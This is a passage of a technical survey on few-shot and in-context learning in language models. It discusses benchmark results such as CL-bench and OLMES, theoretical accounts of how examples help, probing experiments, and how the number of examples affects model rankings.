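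More examples do not help on every kind of task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with up to 128 examples. On classification, the instruction-tuned models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. On mathematics and detective stories, where the examples included worked reasoning, the same models' performance was unstable and often got worse. Even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy. Reasoning models such as QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1 mostly improved.

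Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. When Chung and colleagues switched off its reasoning, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. With reasoning on, it wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 examples than with 16. They interpret this as a sign that it had learned the procedures, but it may also have copied the length or style of the solutions in the prompt.

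This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that one to three worked examples lowered reasoning models' accuracy on harder tests. The geometry comparison starts at 16 examples, so it does not show whether 128 examples were better than none. The examples also differed. Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar solved problems, a method that Chung and colleagues found works poorly for reasoning tasks. Similar examples helped the models sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, but similar examples did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones on mathematics and detective stories.

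An unfamiliar writing style is a less likely cause of the losses Wang and colleagues found, because two of their models had been trained on solutions in the same style as the examples.

The order of the examples also mattered. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same worked examples five times, scores varied more as the number of examples grew, though the variation stayed low on classification. Arranging 64 examples to move gradually between related problems raised one mathematics score by 5.4 points.

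They conclude that reasoning models really learn from many worked examples, as a student learns from a well-ordered course. The result is compatible with this, but sensitivity to order is weak evidence for it because GPT-3 was also sensitive to order, and much of that came from its tendency to repeat the labels of recent examples. School mathematics is also familiar to the models, so the examples may have prompted them to use methods they already had. A many-shot test with invented mathematical rules would better separate these explanations.

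### Learning from a manual or an invented legal code

The benchmark CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models can learn from long documents as well as examples. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 sets of material written by experts. Some sets describe invented legal systems or programming languages, some alter real facts, and others contain specialised or very recent information. The average input is about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000.

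One task gives the model the documentation for a drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demands a function that skips the safety checks, but no such function exists. A correct response must refuse this demand and offer a valid procedure that includes the documented request for airspace clearance. Gemini 3 Pro refused but left out the clearance request, so it failed.

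To check that the tasks depend on the material, Dou and colleagues removed it from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them. These are the percentages that five of the ten models they tested solved with the material present, all with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Access | All tasks | Discovery and simulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 21.1 | 15.1 |
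| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 17.6 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 13.2 | 8.0 |

The two best models are closed, but an open model beat Gemini 3 Pro. A newer model, GPT-5.4, led the benchmark with 27.9% on 24 May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The increase from 0.9% to 23.7% is strong evidence that GPT-5.1 can use information it did not have from training. The material also contains instructions about the form of the answer, so removing all of it does not show how much of the increase came from new knowledge. A cleaner comparison would keep those instructions in the prompt and remove only the facts and rules needed to work out the answer.

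The low scores also partly reflect strict marking. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a response counts as a solution only if it satisfies every item on the task's checklist. The checklists average nearly 17 items. In a task about an electron moving through a magnetic field, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle but failed because it did not explain an assumption or state the units of its position variables. Among GPT-5.1's failed responses, 35% contained a format error, often alongside other mistakes.

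### Stated rules and rules inferred from examples

In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues, in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined what the CL-bench checklists reward. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort satisfied 76% of the individual items but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed only one item on another 281 tasks, so allowing one missed item per task would raise its score to about 37%.

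They sorted the checklist items into two main types. "Content" items concern the facts an answer states, while "specification" items concern whether it follows local rules about form, procedure, checks or required actions. Suppose a manual says that a log must include the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. Noticing the missing number is content, and writing the flag is specification. By their count, 55.4% of the items are specification, 22.6% are content and the rest are ambiguous.

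Zhong and colleagues then looked for the source of each specification item in the material:

| Source of the requirement | Share of specification items |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 71.6% |
| Validation pattern | 21.1% |
| Implicit example | 2.0% |
| Convention or repeated structure | 0.8% |
| Too little text to judge | 4.1% |
| Not derivable from the material | 0.4% |

These shares apply only to the specification items. About 40% of all checklist items are specifications that the material states explicitly, and about 1% are specifications that a model has to infer from an example. CL-bench therefore mainly tests whether a model can find stated rules in a long document and follow them. This is learning from a prompt in the broad sense, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn an unstated rule from a few solved examples.

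The discovery and simulation tasks come closest to testing whether a model can infer a rule, since some require it to find a law in experimental data. The ten models solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks in this category, about 6 percentage points less than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws is harder than applying stated ones. But this category also has the longest material, averaging 16,700 tokens, and longer material lowered scores throughout the benchmark. The category also mixes different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data, more than its overall average, and 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the simulation tasks, which need not involve inferring a law from data.

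A change in procedure can also raise the CL-bench score without adding information about the task. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the local requirements, write an answer, check it against the list and repair any failures. This raised GPT-5.1 from 22.55% to 28.14%, slightly above the score that GPT-5.4 had reached in May. The gain depended on the content of the list, since lists from other tasks lowered the score below its starting point. Twelve other methods, including several that retrieve relevant passages, each added less than one point. The model's lists covered 94.4% of the specification items, even though it had not seen the checklists. It could therefore usually find the requirements when asked to look for them, but on most tasks it still failed to satisfy them all.

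## Theories and measurements of what happens inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from scores alone why a model fails to use information in its prompt, as GPT-5.1 did on CL-bench, or what changes when examples lead the model to use it. Some have therefore modelled in-context learning as a known mathematical procedure, such as Bayesian inference or gradient descent, and worked out how a model following that procedure should respond to examples. Others have measured what happens inside open models as they read a prompt.

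### Examples as evidence about a known task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from ordinary documents. To predict the next word of a short biography, a model has to work out that it is reading a biography. They argue that a model treats a few-shot prompt in the same way, by inferring which task the examples have in common:

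p(answer | prompt) = sum over known tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose a model knows two ways to continue after a name, by giving a nationality or an occupation, and at first gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. Each example is six times as likely under the nationality task as under the occupation task. The model answers "Polish" with 80% probability if the task is nationality and 5% if it is occupation. These invented numbers give:

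| Examples | Belief that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 72% | 59% |
| 2 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% |

Three examples raise the probability of the answer by more than 50 percentage points, although they contain no information about Marie Curie. More examples cannot raise it above 80%, because that limit reflects how well the model had already learned the answer. GPT-3's translation from Romanian followed the same pattern.

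The inputs in few-shot examples also provide evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples can reduce errors for this reason. This evidence may help explain why random labels often do little harm.

To test the theory, they trained small models on artificial documents, each generated from one of five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The models failed to learn patterns from prompts when those patterns were absent from training. Models trained on only one pattern did not benefit from examples.

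The theory assumes that the task was in the training data, so it cannot show whether a model could learn a task that wasn't. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023).

This theory also does not distinguish between few-shot gains that come from showing the form of the answer and those that come from identifying the question, although it explains how both could arise. A "task" in the theory can include the form of the answer, so an example that only shows a one-word reply shifts the model's estimate of the task in the same way as one that identifies the question.

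### A few examples retrieve a task, many teach one

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) extends the theory to tasks that are close but not identical to known ones. In their mathematical model, training tasks form groups of similar functions. Examples in the prompt change the probability assigned to each group and move each group's typical function towards the one in the prompt.

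The first change can happen much faster. Suppose tasks in one group multiply their input by about 1, and tasks in another by about −1. The multipliers have a variance of 0.05 within each group, the noise variance is 1, and every example pairs the input 1 with the output 0.5. Four examples then raise the probability of the first group from 50% to 97%, but lower the estimated multiplier within that group only from 1 to 0.92. After 100 examples, the estimate is still 0.58. The model therefore retrieves the nearest known task within a few examples and takes many more to learn the actual one.

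On their conference poster, Lin and Lee show this with a version of GPT-3.5. The prompt redefines the symbol "@" through examples such as "1 @ 5 = 7" and "4 @ 4 = 9", where each answer is the ordinary sum plus one. After three examples, the model gave "5 @ 8" a 93% probability of being 13, the ordinary sum. Thirty more examples moved 66% of the probability to 14, the answer that fits the rule.

GPT-4 went through the same transition on a similar test of biased addition. These are the percentages of its answers that matched each rule, converted from Lin and Lee's error rates:

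| Examples | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

When answers are scored as ordinary addition, two examples with incorrect sums raise GPT-4's score by 41 points. For biased addition, nearly all the gain comes after the second example. GPT-4 must have learned the bias from the prompt, but it still relies on arithmetic from training to apply it.

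The theory also predicts that a few examples can hurt if they lead the model to retrieve the wrong task. Lin and Lee suggest this explains GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA with a single example. They also showed GPT-3.5 the English question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asked about a banana in English. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, having retrieved question answering instead of translation. Xie and colleagues suggest that such dips occur because the unusual structure of a few-shot prompt is distracting at first.

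The theory predicts that, as examples with random labels are added, scores will improve while the model retrieves the familiar task and then fall once it starts fitting the labels. Lin and Lee found this fall in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, two Llama 2 models and GPT-4 when they used more than the 32 examples of earlier tests.

The formulas describe an ideal learner of noisy linear functions, with clean labels in the prompt. Language tasks are not linear functions, so the theory can explain the order of the changes but cannot predict how many examples a particular language model will need.

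### Examples as a change of weights

Another theory is that reading examples works like training on them. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer then multiplies the result by a table of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding examples to the prompt has the same effect as leaving them out and changing those weights.

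A case with single numbers shows why. Suppose the weight is 2 and the attention layer passes on 3 without examples and 4 with them. The next layer then produces 6 without examples and 8 with them. A model without examples would also produce 8 if its weight were 8/3. With lists of numbers, where a is the attention layer's output without examples and a′ its output with them, the required change to the weights W is:

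ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives exactly Wa′, but the model's actual weights do not change. The required ΔW also depends on the new question, so a set of examples is not exactly equivalent to one fixed round of fine-tuning.

The equation holds for any prompt, even one without solved examples, and for any weights, even random ones, so it cannot show that a model has learned anything. De Wynter's formal argument similarly could not show that a model meets the definition of learning. An example that teaches only the answer format also corresponds to a weight change.

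An earlier result by von Oswald and colleagues makes a stronger claim about a simpler model. Dherin and colleagues reconstruct it for a linear form of attention. With suitably chosen weights, the model's prediction is exactly what one step of gradient descent on the examples would give:

new multiplier = old multiplier − step size × sum of (prediction − correct output) × input

If the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, one update moves the multiplier to 1, halfway to the correct value of 2. This proves that such a model can learn from pairs in its prompt, but not that ordinary training produces those weights in a large language model.

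Dherin and colleagues also compared the implied weight changes with those from real fine-tuning, using a small transformer trained on linear functions. The two sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that the model learned from the pairs, though only in a model trained for that kind of problem.

The accounts have different implications for few-shot gains:

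| Account | What examples change | Expected gain | Task absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Belief about which known task applies | Fast, then level at the model's existing skill | Outside the theory |
| Lin and Lee | That belief first, then the task itself | Fast, sometimes after a dip, then slower growth | Learnable with enough examples |
| von Oswald and colleagues | A function fitted to the pairs | Depends on how informative the pairs are | Learnable if the function can express it |
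| Dherin and colleagues, general equation | Anything the prompt affects | No prediction | No prediction |

A gain that levels off after one or two examples fits the first account, but it could also occur if the model had learned only the answer format. The shape of the curve is better evidence once the evaluator has controlled for format.

### Small models that choose among familiar functions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested what happens when a task is absent from training. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one family of functions, such as linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks. Each prompt contained up to 100 input-output pairs from a new function.

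The models learned new functions from the family they had trained on. On functions from a different family, their errors approached those of the best fit from the training family. A model trained on linear functions, for example, treated quadratic data as if it were linear. Its error also peaked when the number of examples equaled the number of input dimensions, as is known to happen in linear fitting.

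This account combines parts of the earlier ones. Within a family of functions, the model fitted the examples much as gradient descent would, but its training determined which family it used. A model trained on all three families performed about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best model trained on only one.

Wang and colleagues used the same method to examine arbitrary labels. Their models could use labels absent from training if they had trained on enough different labels and the underlying rule was linear, as in training. With a quadratic rule, more varied training labels did not help. They conclude that such models first apply a familiar rule and then look up which label goes with the result. Large language models may do something similar when they sort film reviews into "Foo" and "Bar".

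They also tried to find this preference for familiar tasks in real language models:

- Each sentence in one test could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. As the number of examples grew, the model increasingly used the criterion that fitted them.
- In another test, the correct answer was spelled backwards. Given a country, the model should have written its capital in reverse, but Llama 3 8B more often reversed the country's name.
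- A third test assigned words to ten categories by applying a random rule to the numbers that Llama 3 8B uses to represent them. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, although it did much better when it could copy answers from earlier in the prompt.

The third result is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama 3 8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, so even a good learner could need many examples to find the rule. A GPT-2 model trained on the task solved it, but that training would also have taught it what kind of rule to expect.

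Researchers know exactly which functions were in the small models' training data, but nobody can list all the functions in a large language model's training data. When a large model learns an invented string puzzle, it may be selecting one of the many string rules in its training text or combining several of them. The small-model results make selection a plausible explanation, but they cannot show how much a large model can do by combining what it learned in training.

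### Attention heads for recognition and learning

A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yang and colleagues looked for separate heads responsible for task recognition and task learning. They studied six open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using eight examples in each prompt.

Both scores use the directions inside the model that correspond to the label words. An attention head gets a high recognition score if much of its output lies along any of these directions, and a high learning score if that part of its output favours the correct label over the others.

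Suppose the correct answer is "Positive", the directions for "Positive" and "Negative" are at right angles, and a third direction stands for everything else. One head adds 2 to "Positive", 2 to "Negative" and nothing to the third direction. Its recognition score is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, but its learning score is zero because it doesn't favour either label. Another head adds 0.6 to "Positive", −0.2 to "Negative" and 3 to the third direction. Its recognition score is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63, and its learning score is (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 0.63, or about 1.3.

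The heads with the highest recognition scores overlapped little with those with the highest learning scores. The top recognition heads overlapped more with "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In a few-shot prompt, such a head can match the last "Sentiment:" to the earlier ones and copy the labels that follow them. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning.

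Yang and colleagues also switched heads off and added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples. They report that the recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the labels as a group, and that the learning heads turn it towards the correct label. They trace poor zero-shot performance to a state badly aligned with the labels. This supports the view that examples often raise scores by supplying the label set.

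The learning heads are less informative about new capability because Yang and colleagues define task learning broadly. A high learning score on ordinary film reviews does not show that the examples taught the model to link text to labels. Showing this would require a test with arbitrary or flipped labels.

### Finding the way around a grid of fruit

The fruit-name experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, by Matsutani and colleagues, examines a case where the model seems to have the information it needs before it sees any demonstrations. Each prompt is based on a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid with a different fruit on every square. The model first sees a list of 48 to 80 fruit names from a random walk that moves to a neighbouring square at each step. It then sees solved pairs in which the second fruit is two squares to the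 right of the first, and has to name the fruit two squares to the right of a new one.

If a row reads "lime, cherry, fig", the pair for "lime" is "fig". The walk shows that lime is next to cherry and cherry is next to fig, but the prompt contains no mention of a grid or a direction, and its only instruction is "Complete the pattern."

Here, even a "zero-shot" prompt contains three to ten solved pairs, depending on the map. Each demonstration adds another puzzle with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits are in different places in every puzzle, so the model cannot copy an answer from a demonstration. The closed models improved with demonstrations, but these were not their only source for the rule, since the pairs in the question already illustrated it.

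Matsutani and colleagues tested three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on five maps, using up to 32 demonstrations. All three models improved on every map, though the gains gradually levelled off. They also improved when the demonstrations used maps of a different shape. Three other open models and three closed ones improved as well, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% at 32 demonstrations.

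For the Qwen3 models, the researchers took the most probable fruit on the map as the answer, so the gain cannot have come from fixing unreadable answers or answers outside the label set. A fixed preference for "apple" would not help either, because apple's position changes from puzzle to puzzle.

### Ruling out elimination

A model can still gain without using the map, because demonstrations could teach it to avoid fruits that are already in the prompt. On the grid of 16 squares, each of the eight squares in the left half pairs with the square two steps to its right, so every fruit belongs to exactly one pair. The prompt shows six pairs and the first fruit of a seventh, which uses up 13 fruits. A model that guesses among the other three will be right 33% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing among all 16.

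To test for elimination, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the order of the walk in the question. Shuffling hides which fruits are neighbours but leaves the solved pairs intact, so elimination still works. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, which means that much of their gain probably came from elimination. The closed models did clearly better with the original walk, so they must also have used the order of the fruits.

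The researchers then looked only at answers that were one of the three remaining fruits. Elimination alone would make 33% of these correct. With demonstrations, the percentage correct was higher than both 33% and the zero-shot value. The increase was modest in Llama 3.2 3B and large in the closed models.

Scores also fell substantially when the demonstrations left out their walks or their solved pairs, or when random fruits replaced the answers in the pairs. The extra text or the list-like format alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the higher scores.

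### A map the model already had

Matsutani and colleagues next checked whether demonstrations help the open models build a better map. They used a probe, a small separate program that learns to read information from a model's internal numbers. It gives each fruit a position and predicts that fruits close together are neighbours. Its score is the chance that it places a random pair of neighbours closer together than a random pair of non-neighbours, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

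In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the average score on the 16-square grid was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16 demonstrations. The model had therefore already picked up a good part of the map from the walk, and demonstrations did not make the map easier to recover.

Demonstrations changed where the model stored the information that the probes read. In the last layer, a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored 0.66 on prompts with 16 demonstrations, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on prompts with 16. The location hardly changed between 16 and 32 demonstrations. With demonstrations, the model also gave more of its attention to the walk and less to the solved pairs when choosing an answer.

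A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test for use, the researchers removed the directions that carried the map from the model's internal numbers and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. As a comparison, they removed equally large amounts along random directions. These are the typical falls in probability for Qwen3-4B on the 16-square grid, converted from the published log-probabilities:

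| What they removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

Removing the map did less damage than removing something random when there were no demonstrations, but twice as much when there were 16. Across the three Qwen3 models and five maps, removing the map did more damage than the random removal in 1 of 15 cases without demonstrations and in 9 of 15 with them. Adding demonstrations increased the damage from removing the map, relative to the random removal, in all 15 cases, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

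Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on its map, but the figures support this only when removing the map is compared with random removal. Removing the map did more damage with demonstrations than without them in just 8 of the 15 cases, while random removal did less damage in all 15. Demonstrations may therefore produce part of the result by making the model more robust to interference in general.

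The removal was also incomplete, since a new probe still scored about 0.7 in the middle layer after 20 rounds. The measured drops may therefore understate how much the model uses the map. Because the probe was linear, it could also have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

If the conclusion is right, this part of the gain is not clearly either surface calibration or new knowledge. The model gets better at telling which allowed answer is correct, so more than the format has changed. But it takes the map from the walk in the question. The demonstrations contain no information about where those fruits are and only give the model practice in using a map to continue the pairs.

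The researchers did not report a comparison between the demonstrations and a clear instruction explaining that the fruits lie on a grid and that every pair makes the same move. If the instruction raised the scores as much as the demonstrations did, the gain would look like task recognition rather than a new capability. A model allowed to reason at length, which the closed models were not, might also work out the grid without demonstrations.

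Demonstrations from other puzzles, websites and games also improved open models' performance on visual puzzles, web navigation and Othello. The models wrote out their answers in these tasks, so better formatting may explain some of the improvement.

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from the closed models, which clearly used the order of the walk but which outsiders cannot probe. The internal measurements come from the open Qwen3 models, where elimination could account for much of the gain. Probing a larger open model that does clearly worse with a shuffled walk would provide both kinds of evidence from the same model.

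## How benchmarks choose the number of examples

The fruit-grid researchers tested several numbers of demonstrations, so they could see how the gain grew as they added more. A benchmark usually uses one fixed number and reports one score per model. This limits the compute needed and makes the benchmark easy to repeat, but readers can't calculate a few-shot gain from a single score, and the fixed number may suit some models better than others.

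### Why five became common

Benchmarks include examples mainly to help base models, which have no training in following instructions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, calls examples an effective and universal way to convey a task. It gives every model the same five examples for each benchmark.

The number five comes partly from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. MMLU came with a fixed five-example prompt, and most evaluators kept it, which made MMLU scores easier to reproduce than many others. Five examples also take less computation than 25. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work, including the GPT-3 paper, as evidence that using more than five rarely makes a meaningful difference. That may be true of familiar multiple-choice questions, but on most of de Wynter's invented puzzles the models did best with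 far more than five.

Other tests had no standard number of examples. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's popular ranking of open models, used 25 examples for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for Winogrande. HELM, another large benchmark suite, used none for HellaSwag.

Evaluators also disagreed about the question format. Some put only the question in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "iron" and "quartz". Others listed the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. These are ARC-Challenge scores in percent that Gu and colleagues collected or measured:

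| Model | No examples, full answers | 25 examples, full answers | 25 examples, letters | OLMES (5 examples, better format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42.6 | 47.7 | Not given | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not given | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The two Llama models score about the same with full answers, but the newer one leads by 11 points with letters. An evaluator could report either pair of scores as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so readers cannot infer the method from the number of examples alone. For Llama 2 13B, switching to letters raised the score by 8 points, while the OLMES score with five examples is within 0.3 points of the 25-example score.

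### When the same five examples help only one model

Gu and colleagues tested 15 open base models on ARC-Challenge. When answering by letter with five examples, eight of them scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the same eight scored between 31% and 50% with full answers. The evaluators compared only the probabilities of the letters, so unreadable answers cannot explain the low scores. The eight models had some of the knowledge but could not connect an option with its letter, and five examples did not teach them to. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full answers.

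Models seem to learn how to answer lettered multiple-choice questions during pretraining. One version of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, began to do better than guessing on lettered MMLU questions only after about 400 billion tokens of training. OLMES therefore tests every model both with and without lettered choices and keeps the higher score.

Examples can also do harm, as they did when reasoning models copied the wrong method from worked solutions. A fixed count can then reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

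| | Model A (base) | Model B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers, no examples | 70 | 100 |
| Right answers, no examples | 56 | 75 |
| Readable answers, five examples | 100 | 100 |
| Right answers, five examples | 80 | 71 |

Model B leads Model A by 19 points without examples, but Model A leads by 9 points with five examples. Model A's readable answers were 80% correct both with and without examples, so the examples may not have improved its judgment. Model B lost four points with the examples, perhaps because it imitated them. Rankings also changed on AG News, where Llama 3.3 70B placed first of five models without examples and fourth with five examples.

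Which ranking is more useful depends on how the model will be used. Someone who wants to use a model as it is may care a lot that it formats its answers badly, but someone who plans to fine-tune a base model has little reason to.

### What OLMES fixes and what it leaves open

OLMES fixes the wording of the prompt and the examples. Gu and colleagues picked the examples by hand to cover the possible answers evenly, avoiding prompts with four A's and one B. This should limit the model's tendency to repeat the most common label in the prompt, a tendency that lowered some of GPT-3's scores.

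To see how much the choice of examples still mattered, they replaced three of the five examples, changed small details of the wording, and then did both, for five models on three tests. The average of the original score and the three variant scores differed from the original by at most 1.4 points. Individual changes were sometimes larger. With new examples, Llama 2 7B dropped from 57.8% to 55.2% on OpenBookQA, a difference of 13 questions out of 500. That drop is far smaller than the swings from reordering GPT-3's examples, but it is enough to reverse a close ranking.

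OLMES does not correct every answer bias. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, Gu and colleagues considered dividing out a model's general preference for "yes" or "no", but decided against it. They argued that a model should be able to produce such common words without help, especially after seeing them in the examples. A low BoolQ score can therefore still reflect bias. OLMES also always uses five examples, which makes scores comparable between models but does not show how much any model gained from the examples.

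Developers still use the standard. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small open model, follows it and reproduces the published MMLU score of a rival, OLMo 2 1B, exactly. That score is 26.9%, barely above guessing. To save computation, the report gives its separate MMLU results only with letters, a format that the 1-billion-parameter models in the OLMES study could not use either. So the score is perfectly reproducible and says very little about what the model knows. (The report's ten-task OLMES average does use the better format for each task.)

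The OLMo developers have since built a larger suite, OlmoBaseEval, with 43 tasks. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the suite has a separate set of tasks for decisions about small models and converts five short-answer tests to multiple choice. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to compare open models from several developers.

### Giving every model the same training first

Five examples are very little preparation compared with what some models get before release. Developers may mix instruction data into pretraining, or choose training data by checking how trial models do on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which is to train a small classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions and keep the top-scoring 10% of the text.

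Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practices "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it cheating, since the model need not see any test questions, but it can make a well-prepared model look more capable than an unprepared one.

They measured the effect on 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computation in training, so they fitted an equation that allows for this:

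accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log(training computation) − threshold) + θ × newer

Here "newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same training computation. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one group of tests and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other, and fitted the equation again. These are the differences between newer and older models, in percentage points:

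| Test | Before the shared training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, with letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |

About 7% of the difference remained on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K, and neither remainder was statistically significant.

Most of the newer models' original lead on MMLU seems to have come from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than from knowing more. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared full answers instead of letters, the lead fell to less than one point without any fine-tuning.

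The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The equal scores show that the older models could catch up when given the same training, but not that they could already solve the problems, because hundreds of thousands of solved problems can teach mathematics as well as a format.

The MMLU and GSM8K scores from before the shared training came from prompts with five examples, so five examples were not enough to make up for unequal preparation. A zero-shot prompt gives a model even less help. A low zero-shot score may mean only that the model's training included few questions of that kind. A large few-shot gain may have the same cause, in which case the better-prepared model would gain less.

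Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested zero-shot scores directly. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau:

tau = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Without extra training, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties. When every model was fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training questions, tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. The rise was especially large for NQ-Open, which requires a written answer and whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. A zero-shot ranking on one test is therefore a rather poor guide to the ranking on another, and this seems to be largely because models are not equally prepared for each test.

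But the result of the shared training can depend on the material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 problems from each of four collections, and its accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

One proposed method needs only one labelled question. The model first trains on that question and receives a reward for a correct answer. It then trains on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. Before this training, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although a variant trained on DeepSeek R1's output kept an advantage.

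The scores behind the 27-point gain come from different papers, so differences in prompts may have increased it. Rewarding the most common answer also makes a model more consistent, so this training teaches more than a format. Still, the result suggests that the base model could already solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

### What laboratories advise and report

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends that users describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. This agrees with the losses on hard mathematics problems that Wang, Liang and colleagues measured in models trained on R1's output.

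The same paper's main results table still includes a few-shot score. It labels DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, as "3-shot" and lists R1's score as 92.2. None of the other 20 rows has an example count, so readers cannot tell from the table alone which of those scores are zero-shot.

OpenAI's advice is milder. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It warns that the examples must match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. OpenAI's more general advice recommends the same order, with fine-tuning as the last resort, and says that showing the desired format makes outputs easier for a program to read. Its illustration is a blank template with headings such as "Company names:", which shows the format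 but includes no solved example.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to start over with the smallest prompt that works instead of keeping every instruction from older prompts. An evaluator who reuses a five-example prompt from 2020 on a current model does roughly the opposite. But OpenAI's advice is about getting good results, and a benchmark also has to treat models alike.

The number of examples developers report ranges from 25 for Meta's Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge to one or none in Yandex's programming tests. Gu and colleagues note that OpenAI, whose models are closed, switched from full answers to letters on ARC-Challenge, as Meta did, while the name "25-shot ARC-Challenge" stayed the same. Differences between such scores may therefore reflect the question format.

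### A case for keeping examples

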